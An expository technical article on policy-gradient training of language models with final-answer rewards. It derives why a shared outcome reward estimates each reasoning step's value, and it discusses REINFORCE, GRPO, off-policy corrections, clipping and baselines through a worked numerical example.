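# Outcome reward as an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate of step-level value in policy gradients

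## Steps, values and final-answer rewards

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program scores the final answer as 0 or 1, and a learning algorithm makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. The program does not grade the intermediate steps, but the final score still carries information about them. Averaged over the ways the model could continue from a given step, the score equals the probability that the model succeeds after taking that step, which is the step's value. The score is therefore an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate of that value. "Monte Carlo" means that the estimate comes from random sampling, and "unbiased" means that it is right on average, although a single score can be far from the probability it estimates.

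### Training on final answers

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, was first used in language-model training to fit models to human preferences. A second model learned to predict which responses people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a later shift in which a fixed function that scores the answer replaces the learned reward model. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems for which such training became central. The method also works outside mathematics and on small models. *Small Search Agents* studies a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learns to answer questions using a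 search tool. The check there is rougher, since it only compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*. The model receives a prompt and generates a reasoning trace that ends in an answer. A check of the answer gives the entire trace a single reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Some implementations give a wrong answer −1, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. The algorithm uses the traces and their rewards to make a small change to the model's parameters, and the updated model generates the next batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 solutions to each, with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it scored the solutions with a learned reward model rather than an answer check.

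### Steps, prefixes and values

A *step* is one unit of generated reasoning, treated as a single action. It can be as short as a token or as long as a paragraph, and the mathematics is the same either way. A *prefix* is the prompt plus all the steps so far, and is the state from which the model samples the next step. The *policy* is the model's probability distribution over next steps given a prefix. A *rollout* is one complete sampled solution, from prompt to final answer, and the *outcome reward*, $R$, is the single score given to that final answer.

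The policy with parameters $\theta$ gives step $a_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ after prefix $s_t$. Appending the step to $s_t$ gives the next prefix, $s_{t+1}$. Unless the model is using a tool, $s_t$ and $a_t$ fully determine $s_{t+1}$, whereas in robotics or board games the next state also depends on the environment.

Two quantities measure how promising a partial solution is. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define them for any task in terms of the sum of future rewards. With a single reward at the end, and no discount for its coming late, that sum is simply $R$, and the definitions shrink to

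$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a].$$

The *prefix value* $V(s)$ is the expected outcome reward from prefix $s$, before the model chooses the next step. The *step value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected outcome reward after prefix $s$ and step $a$. Both assume that the current policy writes the rest. When the reward is 1 or 0, both are probabilities of success. For example, the value of the bare prompt is the fraction of its rollouts that end correctly, which *F-GRPO* calls the per-prompt success probability.

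These quantities depend on the policy as well as the text. A half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.1 under a weak one, because the weak one usually fails to finish it. The values also change whenever training changes the policy.

The two are closely tied. Averaging the step values at a prefix, each weighted by the probability of its step, gives the prefix value:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

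And since a step only lengthens the text, the value of a step equals the value of the prefix it produces, $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. The difference

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

is the step's *advantage*, the change in the expected reward that the step brings about. A positive advantage means that the step is better than what the policy typically writes at that point. It follows from the averaging formula that the advantages at any one prefix, weighted by the probabilities of their steps, sum to zero. Some steps can be better than average only if others are worse.

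### The REINFORCE update

The *score* of a step is the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Sutton and Barto call it the eligibility vector and explain it as the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of repeating the action. The term "score" comes from statistics and is unrelated to the score that an answer receives. The *step coefficient* is the number that multiplies a step's score in the parameter update. A positive coefficient moves the parameters toward making the step more likely, a negative one moves them toward making it less likely, and zero leaves the step out of the update.

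The oldest and simplest rule of this kind is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In its version for tasks with one reward at the end, the rule adds up the scores of all the steps in a rollout, multiplies the sum by the outcome reward, and moves the parameters by a small multiple $\alpha$ of the result:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

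Every step of the rollout therefore has the same step coefficient, $R$. Williams proved that this update, averaged over rollouts, points along the gradient of the expected reward. Any one update may point elsewhere, but on average the updates move the parameters toward higher reward.

The reason is short. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that training should increase, the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where the sum runs over all possible rollouts $\tau$ and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces $\tau$. Nobody can carry out that sum, since the number of possible solutions is astronomical. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over rollouts, which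 sampling can approximate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \big].$$

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log-probability is a sum over steps, and the gradient on the right is the sum of the steps' scores. A paragraph's score is likewise the sum of its tokens' scores, so this update is the same whether a solution is divided into tokens or paragraphs.

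Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture slides describe the rule as imitation weighted by reward. Ordinary supervised training raises the probability of every step in a set of example solutions. REINFORCE does the same with the model's own solutions, in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, a rollout with a wrong answer has a coefficient of zero, so REINFORCE imitates only the correct rollouts. *DeepSeekMath*, which calls the step coefficient the "gradient coefficient", classes this procedure as online rejection sampling fine-tuning and notes that it reinforces all correct responses equally and penalizes no wrong ones. Steps that occur only in wrong solutions can still lose probability, but only because other steps gain it.

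*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now the standard method. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and replaces each rollout's raw reward with a number that compares it with the other rewards in the group. It therefore doesn't need a critic, a second learned model that predicts values. Because GRPO compares whole rollouts, every token in a rollout again receives the same number when rewards are based on the final answer.

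### One number for every step

A solution of several thousand tokens may contain a decisive idea, routine algebra, a mistake, its correction and a good deal of padding, yet every token receives the same coefficient. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) treats this as the central limitation of GRPO and related methods. It is therefore puzzling how training can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is much older than language models. Williams found that REINFORCE was especially slow on tasks with a single reward after many steps. This didn't surprise him, because the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps. The Stanford slides illustrate this with a simulated robot that gains reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward. In one trial, the robot takes a small step forward and then falls over backward. If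 the update weights every action by the trial's total reward, it discourages the step forward along with the fall.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) regards credit assignment as the core bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has complained about this kind of training on similar grounds. *VeriGate* (2026) is more careful than most, saying only that GRPO has no *explicit* mechanism for crediting individual steps. That is true, but GRPO does have an implicit one, because the reward shared by all steps is an unbiased estimate of each step's own value.

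### A worked example

In an invented example, the prompt is a word problem, and the model works through it in two steps before giving an answer. The first step sets the problem up as an equation, and this setup is sound with probability 0.5 and flawed otherwise.

After a sound setup, the model works carefully with probability 0.6, and its answer is then right with probability 0.9. It works carelessly with probability 0.4, and its answer is then right with probability 0.65. The value of the prefix ending in the sound setup is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8.

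After a flawed setup, the model makes a partial repair half the time and then reaches a right answer with probability 0.3. Otherwise it makes no repair and succeeds with probability 0.1, perhaps because two errors cancel. The value of this prefix is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The prompt leads to each setup half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

| Prefix | Next step | Probability of the step | Step value Q | Prefix value V | Advantage A |
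|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sound setup | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Prompt | Flawed setup | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Prompt, sound setup | Careful work | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Prompt, sound setup | Careless work | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Prompt, flawed setup | Partial repair | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Prompt, flawed setup | No repair | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

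Value and advantage can rank steps differently. Careless work after a sound setup succeeds 65 times in 100, more than twice as often as a partial repair after a flawed setup. But the careless work has a negative advantage and the repair a positive one, because advantage measures a step only against the alternatives at the same prefix.

Advantages also add up along a rollout. For example, if the chance of success is 0.5 at the prompt, a sound setup adds 0.3 and careful work adds 0.1, then the chance of success at that point is 0.9. The last step brings the total to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

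Suppose REINFORCE updates two parameters from a single rollout. One sets the log-odds of a sound setup (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a flawed one), and the other sets the log-odds of careful work after a sound setup. Williams showed that the score for a two-way choice like this is 1 minus the probability of the sound or careful option if the model took that option, and minus that probability if it did not. Suppose the rollout has a sound setup, careless work and a correct answer, which follows such steps 65 times in 100. The scores are +0.5 for the setup and −0.6 for the work, and the reward multiplies both by 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the update raises the probability of a sound setup from 0.5 to about 0.512, but it also raises the probability of careless work from 0.4 to about 0.414, although careless work has a negative advantage. If the answer had been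 wrong, neither parameter would have changed, even though the setup was sound.

Such cases are common. In an average sample of 200 rollouts, 100 have sound setups, 100 have flawed ones, and 100 of the 200 end in correct answers. Twenty of the correct answers come from flawed setups, 15 after a partial repair and 5 without one, and each of these rollouts makes its flawed setup more likely. Twenty of the wrong answers come from sound setups, 6 after careful work and 14 after careless work, and these setups receive no reward. The reward is therefore at odds with the quality of the setup in 40 of the 200 rollouts. Because the reward doesn't identify which 40, it can separate sound setups from flawed ones only across many rollouts, if at all.

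## Why the final reward estimates the value of every step

In the sample of 200 rollouts, the rewards averaged 0.8 after sound setups and 0.2 after flawed ones, which are exactly the two step values. The match doesn't depend on the invented numbers, and it holds for every step of a rollout.

### The derivation

The starting point is the REINFORCE formula, in which the gradient of the expected reward is the average of the reward times the sum of the steps' scores. It splits into one term per step. With $g_t$ for the score of step $t$,

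$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t} g_t\Big] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[R\, g_t], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Rollouts differ in length, but this causes no trouble if steps after the end count as having a score of zero.

The law of total expectation allows averaging in two stages: first over all the rollouts that share a given prefix and step, then over prefixes and steps. For a single term this gives

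$$\mathbb{E}[R\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathbb{E}[R\, g_t \mid s_t, a_t] \,\big].$$

The score depends only on the prefix, the step and the parameters. Within the inner average it is therefore a constant and can move outside:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, g_t\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t] \,\big] = \mathbb{E}[\, Q(s_t,a_t)\, g_t \,].$$

The last equality is just the definition of $Q$. Adding the terms up again,

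$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R\, g_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} Q(s_t,a_t)\, g_t\Big].$$

We can calculate the middle sum from a single rollout. It has the same average as the sum on the right, which weights each step by its own unknown value.

Of the 200 rollouts, 40 contain careless work after a sound setup, and 26 of these end in a correct answer. Their average reward is 26/40 = 0.65, which matches the value of the careless step in the earlier table. The next table extends this check to the update of the parameter that sets the log-odds of careful work.

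| Work after a sound setup | Rollouts | Correct | Score | Sum of R × score | Sum of Q × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 54 | +0.4 | 54 × 0.4 = 21.6 | 60 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 21.6 |
| Careless | 40 | 26 | −0.6 | 26 × (−0.6) = −15.6 | 40 × 0.65 × (−0.6) = −15.6 |

Both sums come to 6.0, or 0.03 per rollout, which matches the result from calculus. Raising the log-odds changes the probability of careful work at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Careful work is worth 0.25 more than careless work, and half of all rollouts reach this choice, so the derivative is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.03. The average update makes careless work less likely, even though the single update worked out earlier made it more likely.

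When a rollout with careless work ends correctly, its setup and its careless step both receive a reward of 1. For the setup, that 1 is a sample from a distribution with mean 0.8, because 80 of the 100 sound setups succeed. For the careless step, it is a sample from a distribution with mean 0.65. The same reward estimates a different value at each step because each step has its own set of possible continuations.

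### Where the result comes from

Williams already had the key idea in 1992. His networks consisted of units with random outputs, and his proof begins by writing the gradient for one unit in terms of the expected reward given that unit's input and output. This expected reward corresponds to $Q$, with the input in place of the prefix and the output in place of the step. For a sequence that earns one reward at the end, he "unfolded" the network in time by making a copy of it for each time step. He then treated each copy as if it had its own weights, applied the single-step result to every copy and added up the results.

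Williams stated his theorem in terms of the reward, however, and not of values. In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put $Q$ into the formula itself. Their policy gradient theorem reads, in the notation used here,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the score, this is the right-hand side of the derivation written as a sum instead of an average. The theorem is more general, though. It covers rewards that arrive at any time and environments that respond at random.

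The gradient has no term for the change in $d(s)$, even though changing the parameters changes which prefixes the model reaches. No such term is needed because the $Q$ of an earlier step already accounts for where that step leads. Sutton and colleagues drew attention to this absence, which makes the gradient easy to estimate by sampling.

They then noted that $Q$ is normally unknown, and that replacing it with the observed return gives Williams's algorithm. They judged that this algorithm learned far more slowly than methods with a learned value function and had attracted little attention. But according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models now default to Monte Carlo updates, which give every token the signal from the complete rollout.

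### Two claims called "unbiased"

The derivation supports two different statements, and the literature uses the word "unbiased" for both.

"Unbiased" can describe either the reward or the update. Given a prefix and a step, the average of the reward $R$ is the step's value, $Q(s_t,a_t)$. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) use this sense in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* when they call the return an unbiased but high-variance sample of the action's value. The average of the update $\sum_t R\,g_t$ is the gradient of the expected reward, which is what Williams meant by an "unbiased estimate".

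An unbiased value estimate and an unbiased gradient can each occur without the other. If a trainer subtracts 0.5 from every reward, the result no longer estimates $Q$, but the average update stays the same. If an old version of the model writes the first half of each solution and the current version writes the rest, the reward is still an unbiased estimate of the value of each step in the second half under the current model. But the first halves follow the old model's distribution, so the average update is not the gradient of the current model's expected reward.

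Steps in the same rollout share a final reward, but they can receive different credit on average. The setup and the careless work above have the same reward in every rollout where both occur, yet their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.65. Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same number, and conclude that it provides credit between rollouts but none within them. The theorem is right about any one rollout, but the conclusion is a common overstatement that confuses a sampled reward with its average. *OPPO* (2026), which proposes a method for scoring individual tokens, is more careful. It allows any per-token coefficient that is unbiased for $Q$ when multiplied by the token's score, and a shared final reward meets that condition.

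### One action or thousands

Language-model training can be described as treating a whole answer as one action with one reward, or as treating each token as a separate action. If the final reward weights every token, both descriptions give the same policy-gradient estimate, so the token-level view is neither noisier nor better at assigning credit.

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected a mistake of this kind. On a podcast, Jang had said that treating tokens as separate actions gives a higher variance than treating the answer as one action, because variance grows quadratically with length. The correction, dated 19 May 2026, sets the two estimators side by side:

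$$\hat g_{\text{single}} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \hat g_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onward. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t = R(y)$ for every $t$, and the two expressions are equal for each sampled rollout, so they have the same variance. In the worst case, that variance grows quadratically with the answer's length $T$, however we define an action, because the variance of a sum of $T$ terms includes $T(T-1)/2$ covariances.

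*Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the whole-answer version and notes that it leaves token-level credit assignment unsolved. Jang's algebra shows that rewriting the problem in terms of tokens would not solve it either. The token-level version differs in substance only if it uses extra information, such as rewards for individual steps or a critic.

An action can also be any size in between. In *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a full reasoning step as one action and point out that the definition of an action is flexible. In the worked example, the setup and the work after it could count as one long step. The prompt would then have four possible next steps, with values of 0.9, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.1. The value of a sound setup alone is still the weighted average of the first two: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8. A longer step's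 value reflects more of the solution, but the update calculated from each rollout stays the same.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

Pang and Wang (2026) restate the result in terms of progress in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They sought to explain why training on final answers alone can favor one way of reasoning over another. In their experiments, a model had to find inputs that make a given function produce a given output. It could derive them step by step or try candidates by brute force.

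They write $p(s)$ for the probability of success from prefix $s$, which is the prefix value $V(s)$ for a reward of 1 or 0, and $\Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$ for the change that step $t$ brings. Their Proposition 1 says that the advantage of a step equals this change, and that

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Delta p_t\, g_t\Big].$$

A step has the same value as the prefix it produces, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = p(s_{t+1})$. Subtracting $p(s_t)$ as a baseline gives $\Delta p_t$ and leaves the average update unchanged. Over a whole rollout, these changes sum to the reward minus the prompt's value.

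Unlike the derivation above, the proposition assumes that a step fully determines the next prefix. If the model calls a search tool, the next prefix also contains the tool's results. The observed change in $p$ then depends partly on random variation in those results, and only its average over possible results equals the advantage.

Pang and Wang's claim that policy gradients credit each token by the bits of information it produces is only loosely true. A token that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% yields one bit, and so does a token that raises it from 50% to 100%, since both double the chance. But the first token's advantage is 0.01 and the second's is 0.5, so outcome reward gives much less credit for the same amount of information when success is still unlikely.

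### Rewards along the way, and discounting

The derivation relies on the whole reward arriving at the end. If some of it arrives earlier, for example after each turn of a conversation, the total includes rewards that a later step could not have affected. A step's value counts only future rewards, so the total no longer estimates it.

The remedy is the *reward-to-go*, the sum $G_t$ of the rewards from step $t$ onward. Shen and colleagues show that leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the average update. Given the prefix, those rewards are fixed and the average score is zero, so the product of the two also averages to zero. The average score is zero because weighting each possible step's score by the step's probability gives the gradient of that probability. The probabilities of all possible steps always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Leaving out the earlier rewards reduces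 variance because, as Jang notes, they only add noise to a step's coefficient. Williams had remarked in 1992 that such tasks allow better credit assignment, by treating one episode as many overlapping ones, but did not work out the details.

By the same argument, the bias that Mishra and colleagues find in GRPO doesn't affect the average update. In tasks with several rewarded turns, GRPO compares the total reward with an estimate of the prompt's value. They calculate that the resulting bias equals the past rewards plus the difference between the current prefix value and the prompt's value, and say that it grows with each turn. This does make GRPO's coefficient a bad estimate of a step's advantage, but both parts of the bias depend only on the prefix, so they drop out of the update on average.

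Discounting also breaks the identity. Many reinforcement learning tasks multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay, partly because the sum of rewards could otherwise be infinite. Sutton and colleagues allow $\gamma = 1$ only in tasks that end. Generating an answer does end, and Shen and colleagues describe $\gamma = 1$ as standard for language models.

With $\gamma = 0.999$ per token, a token 2,000 tokens before the end of a correct answer would have a coefficient of about 0.135 instead of 1. The token's value would no longer be a probability of success, because it would also depend on how soon the answer comes. The size of a step would also matter, because discounting once per paragraph gives different results from discounting once per token. Some implementations keep a discount slightly below 1 in the formula that combines a critic's predictions to control noise,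 but leave the final reward undiscounted.

### Selecting rollouts by their outcome

The average of $R$ over all rollouts that pass through a step equals $Q$ for that step. If the trainer discards some of these rollouts because of how they ended, the average over the rest generally differs from $Q$.

The effect on training depends on the rule. If the trainer keeps only correct rollouts, every remaining reward is 1, so the rewards no longer provide information about the value of a step. That information is still present in how often each kind of step appears. Careless work made up 40% of the work after sound setups before filtering, but it makes up only 26 of the 80 remaining cases, or 32.5%. Imitating the correct rollouts moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, because REINFORCE gives wrong rollouts a coefficient of zero. The update is larger, however, especially on hard prompts,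 because it is divided by the number of correct rollouts instead of the number of samples.

Pang and Wang, like many others, discard groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. If the model solves a prompt 80% of the time and each group has two rollouts, every remaining pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, so the average reward in the remaining data is 0.5 instead of 0.8. This is fairly harmless in GRPO, because a group with equal rewards has coefficients of zero and would have contributed nothing. The filter changes how much weight each prompt has in a batch.

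Dropping rollouts for reasons other than correctness biases the estimate more. Suppose that after a given step, 60% of rollouts are correct, 10% are wrong, and 30% reach the length limit before giving an answer. The step's value is 0.6. If the trainer drops the unfinished rollouts, the average reward rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the update no longer penalizes the step for leading to overlong solutions. Liu and colleagues define the task so that reaching the limit is one way a solution can end. If that ending gets a reward of 0, the expected final reward equals the step's value.

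### Rollouts from an older model

So far we have assumed that the policy that generates the rollouts is the same one being updated. In real systems this is only approximately true, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, generating text is slow, so trainers often split a large batch of rollouts into parts and make several updates from it, and the model has already changed by the later updates. Second, one program usually generates the text and another trains the model. Because the two programs do their arithmetic differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with the same parameters.

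*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both effects in nats per token (a gap of 0.02 nats means that two probabilities differ by about 2%). When the generating program used quantized parameters (stored at lower precision), the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 throughout training. When it used an outdated model, the numerical gap was below 0.001, but the gap from outdated parameters grew roughly a hundredfold.

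Importance sampling can correct exactly for differences between the current policy and the older policy that generated the rollouts. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of step $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Multiplying each rollout's contribution by the product $\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T$ compensates for rollouts that the older policy generated too often or too rarely, so the average update is again the gradient for the current policy. But the product can be so large for some rollouts that a few of them dominate the update. For example, if every ratio in a 4,000-token rollout were 1.001, the product would be about 54.

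Trainers therefore usually give each token only its own ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\, R\, g_t\Big].$$

Zheng and colleagues justify this as a first-order approximation. They write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and approximate the product of the ratios as $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, which is close when the $\delta_t are small enough for products of two or more of them to be negligible. Differentiating this expression gives the token-level update. In the example with 4,000 ratios of 1.001, the approximation gives 5 instead of 54, because the combined size of the $\delta_t$ over the whole rollout has to be small, not just each one.

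The choice of weight also determines which policy's value the reward estimates. A token's own ratio corrects only the probability of that token. The old policy generated both the prefix and everything after the token, so the reward estimates how often the *old* policy succeeds from that point.

| Weight on the step's score | Frequencies of prefixes | Probability of the step | Step value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
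| None | Old policy | Old policy | Old policy |
| The step's own ratio | Old policy | Current policy | Old policy |
| Product over the whole rollout | Current policy | Current policy | Current policy |

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the advantage by the expected reward under the policy that generated the rollouts. The token-level update equals the true gradient when the policy being trained is the same as that policy. When the two differ, the classical bound on the error of the underlying approximation grows with the square of the sequence length. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, that bound is 1,677, although the quantity being approximated is at most 1. The paper's best new bound is between 4 and 8, depending on what else is known about the two policies, which is much smaller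 but still too large to give a useful guarantee in this case. These bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

Asynchronous systems update the model while it is still generating, so several versions may write parts of one rollout. The reward then estimates the value under that sequence of versions rather than under any single model. The value also depends on the sampling procedure, even when the parameters are fixed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* makes this point about VinePPO, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling several continuations from it. The estimates are unbiased only for the exact procedure that produced the continuations, and feeding the text back into a model can give different results from resuming the original computation.

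*Off-Policy RL* (2025) shows that a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of old rollouts, without any weights, converges to the old policy with each rollout's probability multiplied by its reward. In the worked example, where training can change the setup and the work but not the luck of the final answer, the model would end up with the proportions found among the correct rollouts: 54% sound and careful, 26% sound and careless, 15% flawed with a repair, and 5% flawed without one. Its success rate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 and stop there. With fresh rollouts, training could continue toward 0.9, the rate for a model that always sets the problem up soundly and works carefully.

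### Clipping

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from which GRPO took its treatment of old rollouts, also limits how far a token's probability may move, commonly to 20% in either direction. A token contributes nothing to the gradient if its coefficient is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or if its coefficient is negative and its ratio is below 0.8.

Clipping removes some terms from the sum, depending on the sign of the coefficient and thus on the outcome. As *Off-Policy RL* explains, this biases the update however many rollouts one collects. Clipping does not make the reward a better estimate, but it improves stability, because the approximation behind the token-level weights gets worse as the two policies drift apart. However, Li and colleagues point out that a token with a negative coefficient and a huge ratio is not clipped, so a numerical error can produce a very large update in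 the wrong direction. They propose discarding the whole rollout if the policies diverge too much at any of its tokens.

Zheng and colleagues tested these remedies on a model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When they used each batch for a single update, the plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method. When they made several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and a fix specific to this type of model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The fix makes the training program reuse the parts the model activated when it generated the text, which they concede slightly changes the policy being optimized. Their results fit the theory, since the simplest estimator worked best where its assumptions came closest to holding.

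### What counts as reward

The derivation holds for any score $R$ of a finished rollout, even an inaccurate one, and $Q$ is the expected value of that score. With an automatic checker, the value of a step is the probability that the checker will accept the final answer.

Suppose a checker rejects correct answers written as fractions. If careful work gets the right answer 90% of the time but writes a third of those answers as fractions, its value is 0.6. Careless work that always ends in decimals keeps its value of 0.65. The reward is still an unbiased estimate of both values, so training will now favor careless work on average. More rollouts won't help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

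Random checker errors are less harmful than consistent ones. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$ and rejects a right one with probability $m$, regardless of how the model reached the answer, a step with a true value of $Q$ has an apparent value of $f + (1 - f - m)\,Q$. With both error rates at 10%, the apparent value of careful work is 0.82 instead of 0.9, and that of careless work is 0.62 instead of 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.2, but the order stays the same as long as $f + m$ is below 1.

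A trainer can also change the reward on purpose. Many systems penalize the model for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Shen and colleagues explain that PPO training on human preferences subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the token and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO instead subtracts the penalty from the training objective as a separate term.

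If the penalty is part of the reward, it becomes part of the value. Liu and colleagues define such a value as the expected reward minus the expected penalties on the steps that follow. Two steps may both lead to a correct answer 80% of the time, but if the penalties that follow add up to 3 nats on average for one and 8 for the other, then with $\beta = 0.01$ their values are 0.77 and 0.72. Because some of the reward now arrives before the end, estimating these values requires the reward-to-go. The reward also now depends on the parameters, whereas the derivation treated $R$ as fixed. For rollouts from the current policy this doesn't matter, because the extra term in the gradient is $\beta$ times the average score function, which is zero. With a separate penalty, as in GRPO, $Q$ remains the probability of an accepted answer, and the penalty adds its own gradient that pulls the policy toward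 the reference model.

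## What subtracting a baseline changes

Plain REINFORCE multiplies every step's score by the raw reward. Almost all current trainers first subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected reward, and use the difference as the step coefficient. This coefficient no longer estimates the step's value, and its average can have the opposite sign from the step's advantage. But the average update stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which step the model sampled.

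### The baseline lemma

Let $b$ be any quantity that is already fixed when the policy chooses step $a_t$ at prefix $s_t$. It contributes nothing to the average update there, for the same reason that rewards from before the step contribute nothing: the probabilities of the possible steps sum to 1, so the average score is zero. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\, g_t \mid s_t] = b\, \mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0.$$

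It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}[R\, g_t] = \mathbb{E}[Q(s_t,a_t)\, g_t].$$

The baseline may differ from one prefix to the next and may use information that the policy never sees. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the extra information is statistically independent of the step given the prefix. A reference solution meets this condition, as do the other rollouts for the same prompt and their rewards. The same rollout's later tokens and reward generally do not, because they depend on the step.

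The next table shows how much each rollout with a sound setup changes the worked example's parameter for careful work under four constant baselines. As before, the parameter's score is +0.4 after careful work and −0.6 after careless work.

| Baseline | Coefficient if correct | Coefficient if wrong | Average update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.056 |
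| 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from correct rollouts, and with a baseline of 1, it learns only from wrong ones. Both give the same average update because careless work is more common in wrong rollouts than in correct ones.

The variance is lowest near 0.8, the value of the prefix. The prefix value is only approximately the variance-minimizing baseline, though Mishra and colleagues call it that. The exact variance-minimizing baseline is an average of the reward that weights each step by the squared length of its score, a result that *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) takes from earlier work. Here that baseline is 0.75, below the prefix value, because careless work has the larger score and the lower success rate. Using it instead of 0.8 reduces the variance negligibly, from 0.042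 to 0.041.

### Group means

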